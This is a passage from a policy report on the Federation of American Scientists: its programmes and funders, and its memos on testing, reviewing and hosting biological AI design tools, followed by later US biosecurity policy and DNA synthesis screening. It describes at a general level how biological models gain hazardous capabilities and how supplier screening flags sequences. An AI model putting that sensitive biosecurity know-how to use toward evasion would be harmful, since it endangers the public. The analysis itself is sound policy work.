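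Some overlap was probably unavoidable, because few people worked on both AI and biosecurity in 2023. FAS also acknowledged that the authors disagreed about how dangerous design tools were. Correa's broader defence is that FAS seeks out "an array of voices", and that a young scientist's idea can be as good as a White House veteran's. Expert staff also have to reject weak or hazardous proposals. Even so, "crowdsourced" better describes where the ideas came from than who decided which ones reached the government.

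In 2025, FAS used the open call to seek additions to the NSCEB's final report, according to FAS's *Translating Vision into Action*. By late 2026, the open call was giving priority to ideas about the research system, such as how the government funds science and checks its quality. Someone with a proposal on AI and biological weapons now has a better chance through a sprint or fellowship on that subject, if FAS is running one, than through the open call.

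### The Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship

FAS also runs a longer programme, the Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship, in which people work part-time to get an idea adopted. The 2025 fellowship lasted from January to June and dealt only with AI safety. FAS ran it with the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation. In *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025), FAS staff wrote that many policymakers wanted to act on AI but lacked the time, technical knowledge and staff to develop solutions.

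The six fellows were Maria Dooling, Kateryna Halstead, Jam Kraprayoon, Christopher Maximos, Joe O'Brien and Matteo Pistillo. None of the group's six memos took biosecurity as its main subject. They proposed:

- continuous benchmarking of AI systems;
- a way to assess the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control;
- a national centre for the reliability and security of advanced AI;
- grants to help state and local governments deal with AI;
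- more research on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally;
- more research on AI assurance and security.

FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* sets out the terms for the next group. The fellowship lasts five months, from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027. Fellows work about five hours a week for a $5,000 stipend, or roughly $50 an hour. They attend training and group meetings, have a staff mentor and publish a memo with a plan for persuading the people who would carry out its proposals. FAS mainly sought early- and mid-career people with little public policy experience.

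These fellows put in about 100 hours of work, so they have more at stake than someone who writes an ordinary Day One memo. While they still have FAS's help, they also have to plan how to get the idea adopted. But their formal commitment ends in February, probably well before anyone can tell whether a proposal has worked. FAS may award an extra $1,000 for the most specific and actionable memo and advocacy plan, which rewards good preparation regardless of the eventual result.

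More than 3,700 people applied for the fellowship. FAS's call for applications listed governing catastrophic risks from AI as a theme, but not biosecurity. When FAS announced the fellows on 26 October, it named stronger biosecurity protections as one of the subjects they would work on. In *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026), Clara Langevin of FAS said that Stanford researchers had shown how AI could help engineer phages, viruses that kill bacteria. She saw this as both scientifically promising and a source of harder biosecurity questions. FAS plans to launch the fellows' memos in Washington in the week of 22 February 2027, so their biosecurity proposals are still in preparation.

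## Who pays for the work

FAS's annual revenue grew about twentyfold between 2017, when nearly half of it came from selling assets, and 2024. Growth began in earnest after Daniel Correa launched the Day One Project, and the biggest jump came in his first full year as chief executive. The tax returns on ProPublica give these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Year to June | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
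| 2017 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2018 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2019 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 2022 | 28.9 | 8.4 |
| 2023 | 11.5 | 18.3 |
| 2024 | 29.4 | 27.2 |

FAS's revenue varies more than its spending, probably because it records some multi-year grants in the year a funder promises them. It had a surplus of $20.5 million in 2022 and a deficit of $6.9 million in 2023.

FAS's own fundraising totals are higher than the revenue on its tax returns. Its *Annual Report 2022* puts that year's total at $35 million. Its *FAS Annual Report 2023* gives $51 million in new commitments from 31 funders, more than four times the revenue on that year's tax return. Committed money can take several years to arrive, so the tax returns are the better guide to FAS's size.

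FAS spends only part of those totals on its own policy ideas. As a fiscal sponsor, it handles money for outside projects, including one on organ donation and another on foster care. It also places experts in temporary government jobs.

The 2024 accounts should be read with some caution. FAS filed its audit paperwork late that year, which the auditors blamed on weak controls over financial reporting, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 358091* (2025), a copy of federal audit data. The auditors reported no problems the next year.

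### Foundations, government and individuals

Contributions made up 97% of FAS's revenue in 2024, but the tax return combines foundations, government grants and individual donors under that heading. According to the audit, FAS spent $4.16 million of federal money that year, equal to about 14% of its revenue, all from an Agriculture Department programme for regional food businesses. In the year to June 2025 it spent $7.19 million, all but about $134,000 of it from the same programme, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 395843* (2026). The National Science Foundation has also funded an FAS summit on partnerships with philanthropists, but none of this federal money was for AI or biosecurity.

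Most of the rest comes from foundations. Grantable's *Federation of American Scientists* page, which compiles funders' tax returns, lists $53.7 million from 56 funders between 2020 and 2024. The 30 most recent grants, all from 2024, add up to about $23 million, or 78% of FAS's revenue for the fiscal year. Subtracting federal money and investment income as well leaves roughly 5% from individuals and everyone else. This split is an estimate because funders' accounting years differ from FAS's and some individuals give through organizations such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

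The Walton Family Foundation gave $18.4 million, about a third of the five-year total, mostly through a single $13 million grant for a "Community Funding Accelerator". The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave $4.8 million and the New Venture Fund $4 million. Only two of the 30 grants from 2024 mention AI in their stated purpose: $850,000 from the Carnegie Corporation for work on nuclear command and control, and $750,000 from the Future of Life Institute. None of the 30 mentions biosecurity or biotechnology. Work on AI and biology is therefore a small part of FAS's finances, and a funder could pay for most of it while providing very little of FAS's income.

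### The Future of Life Institute grant

On 11 September 2024 FAS announced that the Future of Life Institute had given it $1.5 million to study how AI affects global risks. The 18-month project covered nuclear weapons, biology, military autonomy and cybersecurity. It was to include workshops with experts and officials, policy sprints, fellows and research, and to end with a global summit in Washington in 2026, according to *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). The institute aims to steer powerful technology away from extreme, large-scale risks, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026).

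The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) grant page, *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)*, gives the same sum and purpose. Grantable lists $750,000 for 2024, half that sum, so FLI probably paid in instalments.

FAS closed the project on 20 May 2026 and published:

- a main report, *Converging Risks: AI and the Future of Global Security*, with a briefing booklet;
- two reports on nuclear weapons, one of them about command and control;
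- one report each on biological risks, military use, cybersecurity and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

The main report assesses each danger by the threat, how vulnerable society is to it and how bad the consequences would be. FAS also held a series of meetings, including a 2025 expert roundtable on AI and biological risk. If FAS had divided the money evenly among the six subject reports, biology would have received about $250,000, but the real figure could be quite different.

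The closing event was an evening gala at the International Spy Museum, with a panel on the report and an awards ceremony. FAS had promised a "global summit", which suggests something larger. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) press release lists the meetings and reports but no sprints or fellows. But FAS ran its first AI safety fellowship during the grant period and may have counted it towards what it had promised.

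One award went to Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, which campaigns on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also lists a grant to Encode for general support. In its press release, FAS named FLI as its partner for the evening but did not mention that FLI funded the winner's organisation. Revanur may well have deserved the award, but guests should have known about the connection.

### Who funds the other programmes

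The Day One Project's backers have included the Ford Foundation and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Day One Project policy accelerator* page records $300,000 for the two years from August 2020. Grantable lists one grant from a Schmidt fund, of $373,319 in 2022, but Schmidt may have given more through other organisations.

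Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for biosecurity work before FAS ran any sprint on AI and biology. It recommended $175,000, probably in 2020, for a study of whether the Biological Weapons Convention needed a science advisory body. It later recommended $480,000 over two years for a fellowship on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. It has also funded other subjects, including $600,000 from its immigration programme for FAS's work on skilled workers' visas. Grantable lists $1.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and $1 million from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Together these make up about 5% of the grant money it lists.

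It is not clear who paid for the 2023 Bio x AI sprint or for FAS's wider work on the bioeconomy, the part of the economy based on biotechnology. FAS's 2022 annual report describes its plans for the bioeconomy without naming a funder. Open Philanthropy is a plausible funder of the sprint because it was already funding FAS's biosecurity work, but its grant descriptions do not mention the sprint.

Stephenson and colleagues did not name a funder for the 2025 AI safety fellowship. FLI is the most likely source, because its grant allowed for fellows and covered the months when the fellowship ran. The current fellowship began four months after the FLI project closed, so it probably depends on other money or a new grant.

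### How grants set the agenda

Funders restricted 99.83% of FAS's money to specific projects in 2022 and 99.6% in 2023. That share may have fallen slightly since then. In 2024 at least $845,000, about 3% of revenue, came as general support, mostly from the Sergey Brin Family Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. FAS therefore has little money to work on subjects that no funder has chosen.

Sometimes the funder picks the subject before FAS applies. In September 2025 FAS won a two-year grant from the Carnegie Corporation, which had called for proposals on emerging technologies and nuclear risks, to study whether new technologies could reveal the location of mobile nuclear launchers. Partners influence the subjects of sprints and accelerators in much the same way. In 2022 FAS ran an accelerator on scientific progress with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and another on global development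 with UnlockAid.

In FAS's 2023 annual report, its manager for grants and development referred to "our customers in government and philanthropy". On its Charity Navigator profile, FAS lists delivering contracted work on time and within budget among its goals, and says it keeps its subjects "flexible and fluid" so they can change with the government's priorities. Its list of priority subjects for the year to June 2024 includes nuclear weapons, energy and education, but neither AI nor biosecurity, although FAS published the Bio x AI memos that year.

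This flexibility helps FAS respond to events, but it makes long-term work difficult. FAS's grants for specific projects typically last one or two years, and the FLI grant lasted 18 months. A proposal to change how the government oversees biological research can easily take longer, especially if an election intervenes. FAS's earlier working group spent more than a decade on how to verify the ban on biological weapons.

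When a grant ends, FAS must find another funder, pay for the work from its small pool of general support, or stop. A pilot can grow if more money follows. The Packard Foundation gave $150,000 in 2025 and another $100,000 in 2026 for an index that tracks changes to federal datasets, and in June 2026 FAS launched a Data Policy Institute that includes this work. FAS says that it also published a policy agenda on extreme heat that year and ran its first state-level sprint, in Colorado. It has not announced anything on that scale for AI and biology since the FLI project closed, though its AI safety fellowship still covers the subject among several others.

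### The dispute over funders' influence

Critics of philanthropy in AI policy argue that a few wealthy funders worried about catastrophe have too much influence in Washington. They say the funders' money draws officials' attention to speculative disasters and away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. The criticism applies to FAS because both Open Philanthropy and FLI have funded it.

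The best-documented complaint about FAS concerned Eric Schmidt's business interests. In 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had a close relationship with OSTP, the White House science office, and had helped fund jobs across the Biden administration. Ben Winters (2022) wrote in *Playing Both Sides*, for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid OSTP staff while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* called Schmidt a primary benefactor of an FAS programme that had placed at least 24 fellows in government, many in posts relevant to his investments. It also reported that OSTP's former general counsel had filed a whistleblower complaint. Senator Chuck Grassley (2023) raised the funding of these jobs in a letter to OSTP's director.

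According to InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, FAS and Schmidt Futures answered that no funder provided more than 30% of the money. A funder with a 30% share could still have a lot of influence, and the conflict of interest would exist even with a smaller share. InfluenceWatch also pointed out that Gilman Louie, FAS's chair, ran America's Frontier Fund, and that Schmidt covered more than a quarter of that fund's operating costs.

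FAS said in its 2022 annual report that no source provided more than 30% of its revenue. In 2024, the Walton Family Foundation's grants to FAS came to $15.4 million, more than half of FAS's revenue for the fiscal year, although FAS may have booked them over several years. The grants were for other subjects, so they give the foundation little reason to influence FAS's work on AI.

FAS opened the Bio x AI sprint 13 months before it announced the FLI grant, and by then it had also helped senators with two bills on AI and biosecurity. This timing makes it less likely that FLI created FAS's interest in AI and biology. Open Philanthropy's influence is more plausible because its biosecurity grants came earlier, but FAS had already worked on biological weapons for decades.

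FAS shares some positions with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) but does not simply repeat its views. Both say that AI is making nuclear, biological and cyber risks worse at the same time, and that the government should act soon. But FLI is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, and it has since publicised a call to prohibit superintelligence. At the end of the project that FLI paid for, FAS's Jedidah Isler warned against "hype, fear or ignorance" and asked for more government capacity and better coordination. A few months later, an FAS memo on testing advanced models supported "the national priority to accelerate American AI innovation".

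FAS also works on harms that AI and other technologies already cause. It planned a 2023 accelerator on racial equity in technology policy and studied how pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, work less well on darker skin. Even at the gala with FLI, one honouree was an actor who had spoken out about chatbots endangering children. These examples count against the claim that worries about catastrophe have crowded out everything else at FAS.

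A funder can influence policy without editing a report, either by choosing an organisation whose views it already likes or by paying for staff on one subject and not another. FLI's grant let FAS spend 18 months on AI and global risk, and Congress heard more about that subject as a result. Personal connections can have a similar effect. Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to oversee its work on American AI policy, and FAS's incoming interim chair, Kumar Garg, runs Renaissance Philanthropy. These connections mean that the people who fund proposals often know the people who write them, though the connections are not improper.

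Defenders of this funding say there is little other money for the work, and FAS's accounts support this claim. Its federal grants pay mainly for food programmes, and general support covers very little. AI companies could afford to pay, but they have a direct commercial interest in the rules.

The defence based on editorial independence is harder to assess. When FAS announced the FLI grant, it described the planned work but did not say who would have final approval of the conclusions. The differences between FAS and FLI suggest that FAS kept control, but a published agreement would be better evidence.

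Disclosure of FAS's funding is mixed. FAS announced the size and purpose of the FLI grant at the start, and both FLI and Open Philanthropy list their grants publicly. But Charity Navigator marked FAS down for not posting its tax forms on its website. An official reading one of the Bio x AI memos would also have had trouble finding out who paid for the sprint, and that information matters more for judging the advice than FAS's total revenue.

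## Proposals for testing and overseeing biological AI models

Three memos from the 2023 Bio x AI sprint proposed ways to oversee biological design tools themselves, before anyone uses one to make an organism. Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose wanted federal scientists to test the tools, Oliver Crook wanted research institutions to review them, and Samuel Curtis wanted the government to host them on computers it could monitor. At the time, hardly anyone except a tool's developers examined it for biological risks. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) reported that nobody had published a third-party biosecurity assessment of a biological AI model. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, had signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release.

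### Federal tests for dangerous capabilities

Executive Order 14110 called for evaluations of AI models' biological capabilities, but governments and companies had concentrated on language models. An evaluator can test a language model with written questions, or by comparing people who use it with people who do not. A protein-design model produces sequences, so evaluators need different tests, as well as experts who can judge the results. Moulange and Rose thought agencies were also struggling to specify which capabilities were most worrying and which tools posed a significant risk.

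A memo for the Federation of American Scientists proposed a joint programme at the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, called Bio Capability Evaluations. Its staff would develop tests for dangerous capabilities and try them on a range of AI tools in a "sandbox", a controlled test facility run by the Energy Department. NIST would set standards for running and securing the tests, and the Department of Health and Human Services would deal with developers. Intelligence agencies would use the results to help estimate what adversaries' biological weapons programmes could do.

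The programme would need $2 million to start and $2 million a year until 2030, which Moulange and Rose wanted to take from existing intelligence funds. The sandbox would cost another $10 million a year, which Congress could authorise in its annual defence bill. This budget was modest compared with the $30–75 million that FAS's 2026 memo on testing AI models' hacking abilities estimated for the first year.

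Moulange and Rose compared their tests to the checks on new drugs and medical devices. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a product, but their memo did not propose letting any agency require developers to hand over a model or block its release. They saw the tests as groundwork for later regulation, which officials could aim at the most dangerous tools instead of the whole field.

A more basic difficulty is that a test cannot separate a harmful capability from a useful one when both are the same ability, as in Moulange and Rose's example of predicting viral mutations. Pannu and colleagues suggested testing mainly for capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic or other large-scale harm, whatever the user intended. That would leave most of biology unaffected, but officials would still have to decide how much capability is too much. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review published by the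 Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Teran (2026) found that several experts thought the field had produced many evaluations without agreeing on red lines, so nobody could turn the results into policy.

Rose and Moulange gave the British government rather different advice in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper they wrote with Smith and others. The paper argued that evaluations were not currently a practical way to assess the risk from biological tools, and recommended regular reviews of the scientific literature, with advice from experts. Both papers agree that good tests did not exist, but the American memo proposed paying to develop them, while the British paper proposed working without them for now. A literature review can cover many more tools than testing can for the same money, but it depends on what developers choose to publish and could miss a capability that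 nobody has noticed.

Moulange and Rose's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, then worked with RAND on an index of the tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber". Some of the red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. In a RAND Europe presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) described the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment. In effect, it addressed Moulange and Rose's 2023 question of what to test first.

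### Checklists and university committees

Crook was concerned that almost no rules governed which design tools people could build, what data they trained them on or how they released them. He proposed that developers complete a checklist and an ethics declaration at each of three stages: research, development and deployment. The Office of Science Policy at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) would lead the drafting, with help from developers, other funders, publishers and nonprofits.

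The checklist would ask for:

- the model's size, computing use and training data;
- its intended use;
- any harmful uses the developers had already identified;
- anything they had done to reduce those risks.

A small multidisciplinary committee at each institution would review the answers and make recommendations. If the committee could not judge the benefits or the outcome was largely unpredictable, it would work with the developers to change their plans. To limit the workload, committees would consider only models that were covered by Executive Order 14110 or counted as dual-use research of concern. NIH and other funders would receive the signed checklists.

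Crook asked for $5 million. Staff, including a "Director of Ethics of AI-enabled Biology", would take $1.5 million, and outreach to institutions $1 million. Another $1.5 million would fund outside researchers to audit the committees and study the checklists' effects, and the last $1 million would pay for evaluating those grants. The estimate did not include the time that developers and committee members would spend, although Crook expected them to do most of the work.

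The obvious weakness is that a university would be policing itself. Committee members would be judging colleagues whose work could bring the university grants and prestige, and they could only make recommendations. To address this, Crook proposed that committees post their proceedings and that the checklists become public once a project ended, so outsiders could challenge a lenient decision. But the developers might already have put the model online by the end of the project.

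Publishing completed checklists carries a risk, because Crook exempted sensitive intellectual property from publication but not hazardous information. A malicious reader could learn which models had dangerous uses and what those uses were. NIH could fix this by letting committees withhold some answers, though that would also make it harder for outsiders to check the committees' work.

One advantage of the proposal is that a committee could raise concerns before the developers had trained anything, when the plan would still be easy to change. The checklists would also give officials basic facts about the field, such as how much computing power different tools need. RAND is developing a similar tool, a calculator that estimates a model's risk from characteristics that developers enter. RAND stresses that the result will not certify that a model is safe.

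### A cloud that the government could monitor

Curtis focused on developers, who could reduce misuse by securing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, or by checking users' identities and limiting what each user could do. But restrictions make a tool less attractive than its competitors. An academic who imposes them may lose users, funding and perhaps a career, so few have a reason to be the first to do so.

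He wanted the federal government to pay for a computing cloud that researchers anywhere could use. Developers could make their tools available through it and would get free hosting in exchange for accepting some oversight. American public servants would run the servers, maintain security, watch for signs of misuse and restrict access where necessary. Researchers with little money could receive grants of computing time, and scientists abroad would keep their access.

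Curtis wanted to build this on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared computing service for researchers that Congress had begun planning in 2020. Executive Order 14110 required the National Science Foundation to start a pilot. But the official plan was to serve mainly researchers and students in the United States. Curtis asked the foundation to consult the State Department, NIH and other agencies about serving international groups, and to write security standards that covered design tools. Other agencies would handle intellectual property and agreements for sharing data across borders.

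The memo gave no cost estimate, a serious omission for a service meant to support researchers worldwide. It also did not define the signs of misuse that staff should look for. An unusual protein design might come from a malicious user or from a scientist with a good idea, and staff would have to tell the two apart without discouraging the scientist. Foreign researchers might also object to American officials monitoring their unpublished work.

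Other biosecurity specialists shared Curtis's interest in access controls. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, based on interviews with more than 20 experts, considered safeguards built into the tools and access options between fully open and fully closed. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's white paper *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) argued that safeguards should be proportionate, weighing the harm they might prevent against their effect on useful research, including vaccine development.

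The cloud would not affect tools that developers released elsewhere. Zakaria reported that the 1,131 tools RAND identified came from 76 countries, and that more than 60% of those in the highest-concern group were open source. Many design tools also need only modest computing power, so free servers might not attract their developers, and export controls on advanced chips would do little to restrain them.

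### One university model under each proposal

Suppose a university laboratory with an NIH grant trains a model to design proteins that attach to human cells. The team hopes to develop medicines, but someone might use the same ability to help a virus infect people. Some of the developers work abroad, and the team plans to let anyone download the model. Open release is normal in this field. Teran noted that in December 2025 the University of Washington open-sourced RFdiffusion3, a protein-design model about ten times faster than its predecessor.

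| | Moulange and Rose | Crook | Curtis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Federal scientists | A university committee, then NIH and other funders | Staff of the federal cloud |
| When | Before release, if the team submits it | During research, development and deployment | While people use it |
| What they could stop | Nothing directly, though the results could support later rules | Nothing directly, though the committee could press for changes | Particular users or uses on the cloud |
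| What they could miss | Models that nobody submits | Work at institutions that do not take part | Copies outside the cloud |

Of the three proposals, only Crook's committee would be involved before training. It could suggest leaving out data on human viruses or ask the team not to publish the weights. But a committee cannot always predict what a model will be able to do, so without the tests that Moulange and Rose wanted, a dangerous ability that emerged in training might go unnoticed. If the tests found one, Curtis's cloud could limit who used it, provided the team had not already released the model.

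The proposals would therefore work better together. NIH could require a committee review as a condition of the grant, have federal scientists test the few models that worried the committee, and require the team to offer the most dangerous models only through the cloud. This would give the government real power to prevent an open release, which none of the memos provided. It would also burden the university much more, and a company without federal funding could still release the same kind of model freely.

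### What the government tested instead

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the government continued to test AI models but concentrated on general-purpose ones. CAISI's predecessor had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The Trump administration renegotiated them and added agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained that the agreements are voluntary and cover tests before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

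In 2024, CAISI's predecessor asked for advice on developing chemistry and biology models safely, including tools that design proteins and viral vectors. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) responded by recommending risk assessments or tests before release for certain biological models, including those whose developers claimed they had capabilities of concern. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's work on DNA screening also covers ways to reduce the risks from design tools. None of this is the dedicated programme that Moulange and Rose proposed.

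In December 2025, Pannu, who was first author on the 2024 evaluations paper, recommended that Congress give CAISI authority to define the small group of biological models that pose risks to society (Pannu 2025). CAISI could then assess those models and leave the rest alone.

The next presidential order on testing AI instead prioritized cybersecurity. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on what they can do in cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*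 (2026). A tool that could design dangerous proteins but not attack a computer network would therefore not qualify.

A practical reason to start with general-purpose models is that CAISI can reach five leading developers through five agreements, whereas design tools come from many laboratories in dozens of countries. But the two kinds of model are becoming harder to separate. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to selected users. Teran reported that it came with a plugin connecting OpenAI's coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

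A federal test of a language model could therefore cover the design tools that the model can operate if evaluators connect them during the test, which they probably should. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warned in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents might help users find alternatives to a restricted tool or restore abilities that its developers had removed. Still, testing the agent would not show what an expert could do by using the design tools directly, and Moulange and Rose had warned that sophisticated state and non-state groups might misuse such tools.

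### From voluntary review to the July 2026 policy

The federal government came closest to Crook's idea in its 2024 policy on dual-use research and dangerous pathogens. In voluntary guidance, it encouraged institutions to review computational research that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of a novel biological agent or a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Reviewers would weigh the risks and benefits, decide whether the work should go ahead and consider how to share the results. The guidance applied regardless of who funded the research.

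It lacked Crook's standard checklist, his three stages and his plan to publish the reviews. The resemblance also does not show that his memo influenced it, since OSTP was already consulting on the rules for dual-use research when FAS published the memo.

Some institutions acted on the guidance. The Van Andel Institute's *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025) set out an internal policy that covered purely computational work, which the federal rules did not require. In April 2025 the National Academies' workshop *Navigating the Benefits and Risks of Publishing Studies of In Silico Modeling* (2025) considered how scientists should publish such computational ("in silico") research. Participants suggested assessing projects early and matching the level of oversight to the risk, according to the National Academies' summary (2025). The following month President Trump ordered officials to revise or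 replace the federal policy.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. The White House released it on 28 July, according to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. It is much stricter than the 2024 policy about laboratory work. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by the possible result instead of by a list of pathogens. The ban covers research with a biological agent that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow:

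- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- helping the agent resist treatment or avoid detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Research that could lead to one of these outcomes may receive federal money only after review. The lead scientist must first state in writing whether the work meets either definition. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution analyse the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, they then prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain of function. A single independent body reviews these documents for the whole government, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation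 to the agency.

These rules have much stronger enforcement than Crook's proposal. The independent body can audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy does not restrict most purely computational research, so the university in the example above could train its protein model and put it online, as long as no entity of concern was involved. If the team then wanted to add one of the model's designs to a virus in a way that might help the virus spread, they would have to stop or go through the review, depending on the risk.

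There is a good case for drawing the line there, because many computer designs do not work and the most serious physical danger arises when someone makes one. Reviewing every model would also burden a large field in which most projects are harmless. But the policy controls researchers through their federal funding, and people without federal grants can also use a model once it is public. Pannu and colleagues had warned that a published computer design could give people a blueprint in places where DNA suppliers do not screen orders.

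The policy leaves AI to an interagency group that OSTP is to convene to follow developments in AI and biology. It sets no deadline for this and gives the group no power over models. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* also distinguished monitoring the technology from banning its use. The policy has no equivalent of the 2024 guidance encouraging institutions to review computational models, so federal policy moved further from Crook's proposal on this point.

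Institutions could nevertheless use the new committees for that purpose, and they have until 16 January 2027 to set them up. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, pointed out that the policy is inconsistent about which institutions need a committee. One passage requires committees only where research might become dangerous gain of function, but another requires them at every institution with federal life sciences funding. On the broader reading, most research universities would soon have a committee that could also review design tools. Each committee must have at least five life sciences experts, however, and a university would probably need to add someone who understands machine learning.

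### Access to computing and to tools

The National Science Foundation launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 and limited it to researchers and educators based in the United States. Curtis had warned that this restriction would make it a poor fit for design-tool developers. The administration's later AI programme for science, the Genesis Mission, includes biotechnology among its priorities. Curtis wanted few if any political or geographic limits, but the November 2025 order that created the mission calls for "uniform and stringent" controls on outside collaborators' access to data, as Teran noted.

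The July 2026 policy goes further by barring agencies from funding life sciences research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The U.S. Government definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so the ban can cover computational projects that would otherwise be allowed. If one of the university's foreign partners were on the list, the government could not fund that partner's share of the work. These limits may keep American money and expertise from hostile programmes, but they cannot stop those programmes from downloading open-source tools.

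Private companies have built something closer to Curtis's idea. Teran described a growing number that offer design services through websites or software connections without releasing the model weights, which lets them monitor users and withdraw access. But each company decides whom to admit and what counts as misuse, and the government may learn little about what the company's most capable tools can do. Curtis's public cloud would have given officials that information and offered academic developers a similar service without a commercial sponsor.

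### Controlling the data

Crook has since worked on training data for biological models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026), which Crook co-wrote, proposed controls on the small share of new data most likely to help a model design dangerous pathogens. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left out data on viral proteins, and the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. Both models performed worse on tasks involving the missing viruses, which supported the paper's approach.

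The Evo 2 example also shows that leaving data out of one model offers little protection if anyone can download the data and train the model on it. Some of the paper's contributors, including Crook, gave Evo 2 additional training on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting which COVID-19 variants would escape immunity.

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore proposed five levels of control for biological data. The vast majority of data would be at level zero, with no restrictions. Level one would include general sequence and structure data on viruses that infect complex organisms, and providers would log access and watch for unusual behaviour. Level four would cover data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural strains.

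For the two highest levels, researchers would run their code on the data inside secure computing environments, and staff would check the results before releasing them. The weights of models trained on the most hazardous data could not leave these environments. This resembles Curtis's cloud, though it would protect the data used to build a tool instead of controlling access to the finished tool. Congress would help pay for a shared system so that small laboratories could afford to comply.

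The paper also rejected some of the thinking behind Crook's 2023 memo. It judged complete self-regulation "likely inappropriate" for these risks and criticised older systems in which NIH, as a major funder, set the rules and institutions largely policed themselves. It proposed that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, whose rules would bind private as well as federally funded scientists. Researchers would still classify their own data first, and institutional or regional committees would check their decisions, but clear rules would leave less to local judgement. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. NIH could issue temporary rules if Congress was slow to act. The paper has nine authors and concerns data, so it does not prove that Crook has given up on checklists for models.

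Data controls also have weaknesses. Bloomfield and colleagues assumed that the most dangerous abilities depend on laboratory data on the effects of viral changes, but acknowledged that some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the levels would need revision. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, because researchers can easily share open data across borders. The board would govern only newly created data, so it could not act against a university that trained its protein model on existing public databases.

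## Proposals for screening synthetic DNA and automated laboratories

Two memos in FAS's 2023 collection covered the step of turning digital designs into biological material. Shrestha Rath called for DNA screening to keep up with AI-designed sequences, and Tessa Alexanian called for comparable checks at automated laboratories. The federal government has since done a good deal about DNA orders but very little about automated laboratories.

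### How suppliers check an order

When a laboratory orders a gene, the supplier's software compares each stretch of the sequence with known sequences to find the closest match. The 2024 federal framework set the length of each stretch at 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025). If the best match belonged to a pathogen or toxin on the government's list of regulated agents, the software flagged it as a "sequence of concern". For orders from abroad, suppliers also used the export control list. They could disregard a match if an unregulated organism had exactly the same sequence, since dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless ones.

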